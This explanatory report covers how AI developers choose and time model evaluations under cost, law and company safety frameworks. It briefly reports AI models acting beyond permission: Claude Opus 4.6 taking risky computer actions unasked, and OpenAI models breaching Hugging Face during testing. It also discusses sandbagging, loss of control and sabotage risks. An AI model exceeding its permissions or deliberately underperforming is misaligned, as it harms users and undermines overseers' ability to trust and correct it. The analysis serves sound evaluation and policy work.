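# Setting priorities among AI evaluations when several aims compete

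## Why AI developers must choose among evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run evaluations while they train a model, before their own staff use it, and before they release it to customers. The results help developers decide whether to train the model further, which safeguards to add and whether to launch. No developer runs every test it could, because testing takes time, computing power, skilled people and access to the right version of the model. The people who ask for tests want them for different reasons, and when resources run short, the developer has to decide whose tests to run first.

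### Kinds of evaluation

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, presents one of the hardest, a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at each problem. The best of the first five models tested solved two.

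A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives an example. Biology novices attempt technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen, some with an AI model and some with only ordinary online resources, and the testers compare the groups' success rates. Evaluators call this a human uplift study.

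Alignment evaluations measure how a model tends to behave. Anthropic reported several in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's evaluations at release). When the model operated a computer on a user's behalf, it sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. For a safeguard evaluation, Anthropic's testers sent the model requests that break the company's usage rules and checked whether it refused.

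Social-impact tests cover effects such as bias. On a standard bias test, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent Claude versions, according to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of a later Anthropic card. The newest version rarely gave a prejudiced answer. Nearly all its errors were replies that the text did not settle the question when it plainly did. Product tests measure whether a model does a job that customers want done, for instance through a controlled experiment in which some users get the old version and some the new.

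### Five aims

Whoever has to accept the risk of releasing a model wants to know whether it could contribute to severe harm and whether its safeguards would hold. Government testers outside the company share this safety aim. A good safety test is one that a dangerous model would be unlikely to pass.

The capability aim belongs mainly to the research staff. They want to know what each change in training did to the model, often from week to week, so they favour tests that are quick, cheap and comparable across versions. Even cheap tests add up when run this often. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites researchers who found that testing every saved version of a model could cost more than the main phase of training it.

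Product and sales teams and their customers pursue the commercial aim, which is to find out whether the model will do paid work well enough at a price someone will accept. Price matters as much as the score. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which one AI system reached 40% accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark for $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171. The legal aim, which matters to the company's lawyers and to regulators, is to have run the tests that statutes such as the EU's AI Act require of the company and to be able to prove it. The reputational aim concerns how a result will look beside a rival's. It matters to executives and communications staff, and to the journalists and prospective recruits who read the published scores.

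A single test can satisfy nearly all of these people. Suppose a developer has its model search real software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. The safety team learns how much the model would help an attacker, the lawyers get evidence for any required risk assessment, and the sales team can show the result to firms that want to find their own flaws first. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that Cisco had built an internal benchmark for its security-focused models with its products in mind. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 lists one cyber benchmark under the model's general capabilities and a suite of others among the tests under the company's safety framework.

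A buyer wants to know what the model does at an ordinary price with its safeguards on. The safety team wants to know the most a determined attacker could get out of it, which requires turning the safeguards off and using a far larger computing budget. Even if the tasks are identical, the company has to pay for both runs.

Human uplift studies, such as those testing whether a chatbot helps novices make a pathogen, can serve safety while doing little for a developer's other aims. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as the most direct measure of risk widely available, but also as so resource intensive that running one for every model may not be feasible. Customers don't choose a chatbot based on the results, so a company that ranked tests by their contribution to sales would put this one last. Research staff also learn little that helps with the next training run, and an alarming result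 can delay the launch.

Conversely, the Forum notes that basic computer use or a longer memory for text can have commercial value without needing an extra risk test, provided they do not meaningfully expand what an adversary could achieve. That advice, from April 2025, considers only misuse. Ten months later, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 acting without permission in settings that included computer use. A feature that seems to add little misuse risk can therefore still warrant an alignment test.

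### Days before release

Developers need to run the most important tests for a release on the model they will release, or one very close to it. Some test earlier snapshots and try to verify that later changes stay within bounds, but the Frontier Model Forum says those techniques are not yet reliable. As a result, these tests start only when the launch is near.

How much testing fits into the time left depends on the kind of test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, described three tiers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks if staff check and write up the results. Standard tests, which add manual work and some probing by experts, take one to two weeks. The heaviest tests, which include full expert attack exercises and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks. A developer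 that allows one week has therefore chosen, perhaps unintentionally, to rely on automated tests.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but only days by 2025. The word "reckless" came from a current tester. Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI insisted that it still prioritized safety, using automated tools and testing near-final models.

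That reply answers part of the criticism. Automation makes benchmarks faster to run, and a model that improves only slightly on its predecessor needs less scrutiny than GPT-4 did, so a shorter testing period proves little by itself. But automation does not speed up a study with human participants, and testing a near-final model does not show how the final changes affected it.

By July 2026 the complaint had spread, and testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the testers or say how many there were, so its report shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Shorter testing periods do fit the pace of releases. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* put the gap between Anthropic's model releases at a month or two and objected that outside testers got only days. At that pace, a study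 of several weeks may finish shortly before the next model replaces the one it examined.

### Computing power

Older benchmarks consisted of questions and answers. Many newer ones test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running commands, checking the results and trying again. Each task is therefore long, and the developer pays for every step.

Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts with nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a total of about $46,000 for 242 full runs, and a median of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. The paper used later data from the same leaderboard, so its total is not the independent reproduction that Hugging Face takes it to be. The cost of a single test varies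 greatly with the model and the software around it.

| Test | One full run | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 | Hugging Face |
| GAIA | Multi-step assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | Replication of 20 research papers | about $9,500 | Hugging Face |
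| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open problems at up to $300 each | about $20,000 | Epoch AI |

Hugging Face acknowledges that these sums still look negligible to a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model. University groups and public institutes struggle with them first, but the costs also multiply for large developers. Agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a sound estimate needs repeated runs, and running the leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. A development cycle can involve dozens of runs, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, with and without safety training, and sampled each one repeatedly on agent tasks. Running a single benchmark, PaperBench, eight times on each of five snapshots would cost about $380,000.

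Falling prices have not helped much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen even as a given level of performance got cheaper, because developers moved to larger models that do more work per question. Using fewer tasks helps with only some evaluations. Hugging Face reports that testers can shrink question-and-answer benchmarks a hundredfold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but that they can save at most about 3.5-fold on agent benchmarks and almost nothing on tests that involve training a model.

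An evaluation that uses too little computing can also give a wrong answer. Testers cap how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised that cap on cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million. The tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time then grew from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to roughly 14. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A safety team that tested only at the lower cap would have reported much weaker attack capabilities. More computing does not always help, though. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

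Better tools, like bigger budgets, can raise a model's measured performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. They conclude that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Because testers looking for dangerous capabilities could always try another tool or a bigger budget, someone has to decide when to stop.

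### Expert staff and access

Expert staff are harder to add than processors. AISI found expert red teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful help out of a model, so laborious that it usually tested each scenario only once. Demand for such people grows as models outgrow the automated tests. Anthropic can easily rule out that a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher if it scores below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, which the essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises as circular.

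Test material can also be scarce. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that he was asked for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy these "zero-days" on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. One leading AI company dismissed the problem, telling him that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet.

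Access to the model is also limited. Outside testers depend on the developer's goodwill, and Axios reports that they often share a single connection with a cap on requests, which they hit before they can run anything large. This makes the other shortages worse. Testers may be able to afford a cyber test that needs tens of millions of tokens per attempt, but not to finish it through a shared connection in the days available. Developers' own teams have an easier time, but they too need versions of the model with the refusals trained out, which someone has to prepare and keep secure.

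### The order of decisions

A developer may have a release candidate ready ten working days before the planned launch. Whoever sets the testing priorities must first establish which decision each test will inform, because some answers are needed before those ten days begin. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026, which supports his argument.

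The company next sets aside part of the ten days for tests required by law or its own safety framework, before it ranks any others. It then helps to ask whether any plausible result from each remaining test would change what the company does, and by how much. This rules out some tests. Different aims will still favour different tests among those left, so someone has to rank them before dividing up the days, the computing power and the experts' hours.

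A company dividing its testing time among evaluations should keep some in reserve. If a light test turns up something alarming on day four, a standard round of one to two weeks may run past the launch date. The company should decide beforehand whether the launch would wait, who has the authority to delay it, and who outside the company can check that they used that authority.

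## What the law requires to be tested, and how thoroughly

A developer choosing tests for a launch has to identify the ones the law requires before it ranks the rest. By the end of 2026, the main rules for the most powerful models come from the European Union and three American states, and a federal order adds a voluntary scheme. The EU rules list risks that a developer must assess, and they describe what counts as a good test. The state laws leave nearly all of that to the developer but require it to publish a testing policy and follow it.

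| Rule | Who it covers | In effect from | Who tests or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", by default those above 10²⁵ training operations | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The developer and usually, under the Code of Practice, outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | January 2026 | The developer |
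| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies as in California | January 2027 | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same thresholds as in California | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The developer, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Models that the administration designates for their cyber abilities | June 2026, voluntary | The government |

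Training operations are the arithmetic steps that go into training a model, and legislators use them as a rough proxy for its power.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to test their models but names no particular test. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*, a developer must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial tests (attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks specific to the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU.

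The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But under *Article 55(2)*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Most developers would find it easier to meet that standard than to justify a different one.

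The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. From that date, it can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's text, lists them in an appendix. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. They must assess manipulation even if good tests for it are hard to find.

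Measure 1.2 of the Code sets the timing of evaluations. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. A trigger might be a certain amount of training or number of users. The developer must also do a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market, and repeat it if something seriously undermines the case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident or access to new tools. The new assessment can reuse earlier work that still applies. If the developer made the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

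Companies face no fixed deadline to complete the full assessment before their own staff start using a model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research considers this stage more important than release. For internal use, the Code relies mainly on the light tests and on a general commitment to continue only if the risks are acceptable.

Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 set out how rigorous the tests must be. Testers must draw out at least as much ability as a realistic attacker could, and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A developer that tested cyber abilities only under a low token limit, like the one AISI raised, would struggle to defend its results if attackers could afford more tokens. The developer must also attack its own safeguards and run some open-ended tests to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

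Evaluation teams need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the results of past tests, and enough computing power to repeat their runs. They also need time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Those four weeks would take up more than half the median gap between a leading company's frontier model releases, which a tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

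However, the 20 days include designing and debugging a test as well as running it and analyzing the results. A developer with a release candidate ready ten working days before launch can therefore comply if it prepared its tests on earlier versions. If the testers get only those ten days, the developer will need a good explanation.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is that a developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that starts looking only when the release candidate is ready will miss its launch date while waiting for the call to close.

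The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must not introduce a materially different way of causing harm. It must also score no higher than the earlier model on light benchmarks of its general abilities and the abilities relevant to the risk, except for minor gains that add no material risk. A small set of light, reliable benchmarks is therefore valuable to the legal team, since results that meet this condition can spare the company an outside evaluation. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because its developer built it to score higher.

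The developer must give the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. The report must contain every relevant evaluation result, at least five random samples of what the model did in each evaluation, and the reasons for going ahead. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it submits an interim version without delay.

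The developer still decides which tests to use for each risk, how many to run and how much risk to accept. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one above the level its model has reached, and must not release a model that fails the developer's own criteria. Two companies could therefore both comply while using quite different tests and thresholds.

The number of companies under these rules is also uncertain. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could capture hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission narrowed it.

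### State laws and the federal order

California's SB 53 neither lists tests nor sets a standard of rigour for them. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

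California's definition is narrower than the EU's. It leaves out mass manipulation, and it appears to leave out cyber attacks that a person directs with a model's help. A company that tested only for the risks in California's definition could miss two of the four that the Code requires it to test for.

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, how it uses third parties, and how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer itself chooses the thresholds and the tests. When it releases a model, or earlier, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how third parties were involved. It can do this in a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three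 months or on another reasonable schedule.

A test that the law leaves optional becomes compulsory once a developer promises it in its published framework, because failing to follow that framework is a violation. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act should add little new testing for a company that already complies in California. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers deploy the same models nationwide.

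Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary, puts the maximum penalty under the act at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

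The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and with its own framework, although DLA Piper calls these audits of AI models. If the framework contains a weak test for biological risk, the auditor can confirm that the company ran it and may recommend better procedures, but the audit duty does not let the auditor order a stronger test. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither California nor New York requires a yearly audit.

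President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified benchmark of cyber ability determines which models qualify, and the administration has yet to define them precisely, according to R&D World. The order specifies a risk and a rough time limit, but developers choose whether to take part. Taking part could still affect a developer's other tests. If the government needs a near-final model for 30 days, the developer must either finish the model earlier or let officials test a version that later changes may make outdated.

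If the developer with ten working days before launch sells in the EU and has signed the Code, it must have adequate evidence on all four listed risks, tests of the safeguards it relies on, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies. If it also meets California's thresholds, it must run the tests it committed to in its framework. A bias test, a product trial or a run on a popular mathematics benchmark is usually optional under these laws, unless the company identifies a systemic risk that calls for it. Other laws, such as those on discrimination or consumer protection, may still give it reasons to run the bias test.

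### Proportionality

The developer still has to choose how demanding each compulsory test should be. The EU law principle of proportionality offers a method, although it was meant to restrain regulators. It requires whatever the AI Office demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, applied the principle to AI testing after a series of workshops at the AI Office. Mougan and Morlock work there but wrote in a personal capacity, not for the Commission. A developer can use the same reasoning to choose among tests that would all satisfy the law.

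A suitable evaluation has at least a minimum of informational value: it tells its user enough about the risk to be worth considering. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria:

- **Realistic:** the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and untidy computer systems.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance, which it cannot do if every model passes or every model fails.
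- **Specific:** it measures abilities that matter for the harm in question.
- **Rigorous:** it is valid and reliable by the standards of measurement science.

A general programming benchmark might be sensitive and rigorous but not specific enough to show whether a model could help break into a hospital's network. Each criterion is a matter of degree, so experts have to judge case by case how much of each is enough.

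Necessity has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the money, computing power, time and staff a company needs to build and run the test. It also includes intrusion, such as when testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt a service. The necessary tests form a Pareto frontier, along which getting more information means accepting more burden.

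Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier. The regulator weighs the likelihood and severity of harm, its confidence in those estimates, the planned scale of release and the size of the company. A study that a large developer can afford might be excessive for a start-up. Mougan and colleagues also consider how far a company created its own constraints. If a developer chose its own launch date and left only ten days for testing, it would have a weak argument that a three-week test was excessive.

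EU law also contains a precautionary principle, and Mougan and colleagues conclude that it gives considerable weight to testing until evaluators are adequately confident in their estimate of the risk. A company will therefore have a better case that testing is too burdensome once it has reduced the uncertainty.

### Three cyber tests

Mougan and colleagues try out the method on a scenario in which a malicious actor uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three ways of testing for this, all of which have a model work through tasks step by step in a controlled environment.

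HonestCyberEval is the simplest. It gives the model specific pieces of code into which the test's designers have inserted flaws, which is help that real attackers don't get. The test is self-contained and cheap to set up and run.

BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work. It includes a wider range of tasks from different stages of an attack, so testers can see at which stage a model fails. But they have to set up and coordinate several computer systems, and each run uses more computing power.

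CyberGym contains a larger and more varied set of flaws, and tests the model on the whole process, from discovering a flaw to exploiting it, in realistic conditions. It also has more examples of each task, which reduces statistical uncertainty. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

Mougan and colleagues consider all three tests suitable for this scenario. They also consider all three necessary, because each offers some level of information at a lower burden than either of the others. HonestCyberEval is the least burdensome way to rule out danger from a weak model. But extra runs of it do little to show how well a strong model would do without hints, because the model gets the hints every time. A fourth test that was as burdensome as BountyBench and revealed no more than HonestCyberEval would be unnecessary. Calling a test necessary therefore keeps it among the options, but does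 not oblige anyone to run all three.

HonestCyberEval, the test that takes the fewest resources, comes first as a screening evaluation because failing it is more informative than passing it. A model that cannot exploit a flaw after being shown the relevant code is unlikely to find and exploit one alone, so the testers may be able to stop there. A model that succeeds may have depended on the hint, so its success is weak evidence that it could carry out real attacks, and the testers then need to run BountyBench or CyberGym.

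A model can fail a test and still be dangerous. It may do badly only because the testers gave it poor tools, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds the condition that any model able to do the dangerous thing must also be able to pass the test. That seems plausible for exploiting a flaw in plain view, but it would not hold if the model could attack by a route that the test did not include. Barnett and Thiergart think the condition is much harder to justify for models acting on their own, which might succeed in ways that no human would try.

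A screening test also wastes time when its result is already obvious. R&D World reports that Mythos, a model Anthropic released only to selected partners, flagged more than 10,000 serious unknown flaws across about 50 organisations. A company with a model like that would learn almost nothing from running HonestCyberEval on its successor. The company should start with the harder tests and use screening tests only for smaller models or for risks where its models are still weak.

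The Code's own rules are tiered, because the results of light tests can oblige a developer to assess a risk more thoroughly. But a developer whose model passes the light tests must still do the full assessment before release. According to the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a developer will often need state-of-the-art methods unless it can conclusively rule out a risk with simpler ones. A single poor score on HonestCyberEval is unlikely to rule out a risk conclusively.

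### What nobody can yet measure

The cyber case relies on descriptions of the three tests, and Mougan and colleagues do not measure how much information each test provides for its cost. They acknowledge that the science needed to measure this is missing. Nobody has established how much informational value a test needs to be suitable.

There is also no accepted way to establish that two tests are equally effective. One may reveal more about a model's ability to find flaws, and the other more about its ability to exploit them. Both results are uncertain and can change with the choice of samples or the set-up. Mougan and colleagues suggest comparing several measures, with their margins of error, and then judging whether any remaining difference matters for the risk being assessed.

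The final step, weighing information against burden, has no agreed metric either, and researchers don't yet know how far they can cut costs without losing information. Mougan and colleagues ask test designers to publish how each test compares with its alternatives in effectiveness and burden. The running costs that Hugging Face collected are a start, but they omit the cost of building a test and the intrusion it causes. For now, a developer that says its cheaper test was just as good is making a judgement, and it should write down its reasons so that a regulator can challenge them.

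### Legal reasons to test, and to avoid testing

The law rewards testing mainly by making it hard for a company to defend not knowing its model's risks. Under the Code, a developer must justify in writing its decision to release a model, which is hard to do without test results. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and test results are the obvious evidence that they were. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, a record of serious testing can also help show that the company took reasonable care.

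But the same record can hurt the company. Suppose a developer runs an optional test and finds that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to distressed teenagers in long conversations. If it launches anyway and a child comes to harm, the family's lawyers can argue that the company knew. Without the test, they would have to argue that it should have known, which is usually harder to prove. If the company has told the public that the product is safe, the result also makes it harder to claim that it said so in good faith. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against running a test unless the company is prepared to act on a bad result.

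A similar incentive affects what companies promise. The law firm Davis Polk notes that California requires large developers to carry out the practices in their published frameworks, which creates an additional compliance risk. A promise to run ten demanding tests is easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing", so the penalty for breaking promises could lead a developer to publish a vaguer framework even if it intends to run the same tests.

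How often this happens is harder to establish. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while concealing its risks to minors. The state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. R&D World describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. The accusations remain unproven. An accusation of concealment depends on what the company knew, so internal test results would be natural evidence for either side. The suit therefore makes the lawyers' fear reasonable, but it does not show that OpenAI or anyone else cancelled a test out of that fear.

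Anthropic published the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 took risky actions without permission, although a plaintiff could quote it, so fear of liability evidently did not stop that test or its publication. But a system card leaves out the tests that a company decided not to run, so published results will always make developers look more willing to test than they are. The testers who complained about shorter testing periods in 2025 and 2026 described lost time and resources, which a company might cut for many reasons besides liability. Liability does give companies an incentive not to test, most clearly in the case of public promises, but this evidence does not show that the incentive has stopped many tests.

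Where it does operate, it should mostly affect optional tests. If the Code requires a test for biological risks, a developer cannot skip it to avoid having a record of those risks. The developer has more freedom to skip exploratory tests, such as those that look for kinds of harm no law or framework mentions. Exploratory tests are also the most likely to find something nobody had prepared for.

### The case for safe harbours

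A legal safe harbour protects people from penalties or lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Supporters of a safe harbour for AI testing can argue that the public gains when a company tests its AI for dangers, so the law should not leave the company worse off for doing so. The protection would matter most for the optional tests that lawyers have most reason to discourage.

Existing rules give testing some protection. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators who test its models after release. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The measure does not protect the developer from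 other parties.

Developers get some protection when they report to governments. According to the Code's recitals, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, and Illinois does the same for the unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that its officials hold. These exemptions reduce the risk of a rival or journalist obtaining an alarming result from the state, but they do not stop a plaintiff from seeking the original from the company in court. California's law also expressly preserves a developer's duties under other laws.

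A fuller safe harbour could bar plaintiffs from using a good-faith test as evidence of fault if the company reported the result promptly and acted on it. But people harmed by a model would lose evidence they need, and a badly written rule would let a company test a product, find it dangerous, file a report and sell it anyway with less risk of liability than before. The protection should therefore cover the decision to test and the record of the findings, but leave the company fully liable if it ignores them. Courts would still have to decide whether a company's response was adequate, so some legal risk would remain.

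Legislators could also discourage developers from skipping tests. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety claims, for example that testers considered every important route to harm and drew out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the reasons given for each assumption, and development would stop if the reasons were inadequate. Leaving out a test would then weaken the company's case for continuing. But Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions, especially for models acting autonomously. A government that applied this rule strictly would have to be ready to halt work on the most advanced models.

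## How company safety frameworks choose which risks to test, and when

After the tests that statutes require, a developer's next priority is the tests it has promised to run in its safety framework, which also sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve companies with one in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A large developer breaks California law if it ignores its own framework, so the wording it chose months earlier partly determines how much of the ten days before a launch it can still use as it chooses.

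### Three frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. A year later, in a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives real help to someone with basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development.

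OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release. It also covers agents that only its own staff will use, if they are a large step up in ability, and major changes to existing models, such as letting customers retrain them. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on a forthcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This meant that OpenAI's tests and experts could no longer show that Astra lacked those abilities, but it did not prove that Astra had them.

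Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The other two concern models in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and models that could greatly speed up AI research. The policy has no threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic still runs many cyber tests, but its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports them separately from the tests under the policy.

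Anthropic has no formal rule for choosing which risks to assess. Its policy covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company must explain in regular Risk Reports how it chose among them. The policy also doesn't specify which tests to run. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance and instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

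Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, commits to checking for these levels throughout a model's life. Before launching a model that has reached one, the laboratory reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

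| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What admits a risk | Meeting all five criteria | Catastrophic scale, with the choice explained in each Risk Report | A foreseeable route from a model's abilities to severe harm |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, in three categories | Four, with none for cyber attacks | Critical Capability Levels in each risk area |
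| When to assess | Before major releases, internal agents and changes | Every three to six months, plus extra analyses for riskier models | Throughout the model's life |
| What a bad result requires | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Publishing the analysis, carrying out planned protections and, in some competitive situations, delay | Mitigation and a safety-case review |

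### OpenAI's admission rule

OpenAI's rule is the most explicit of the three. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable.

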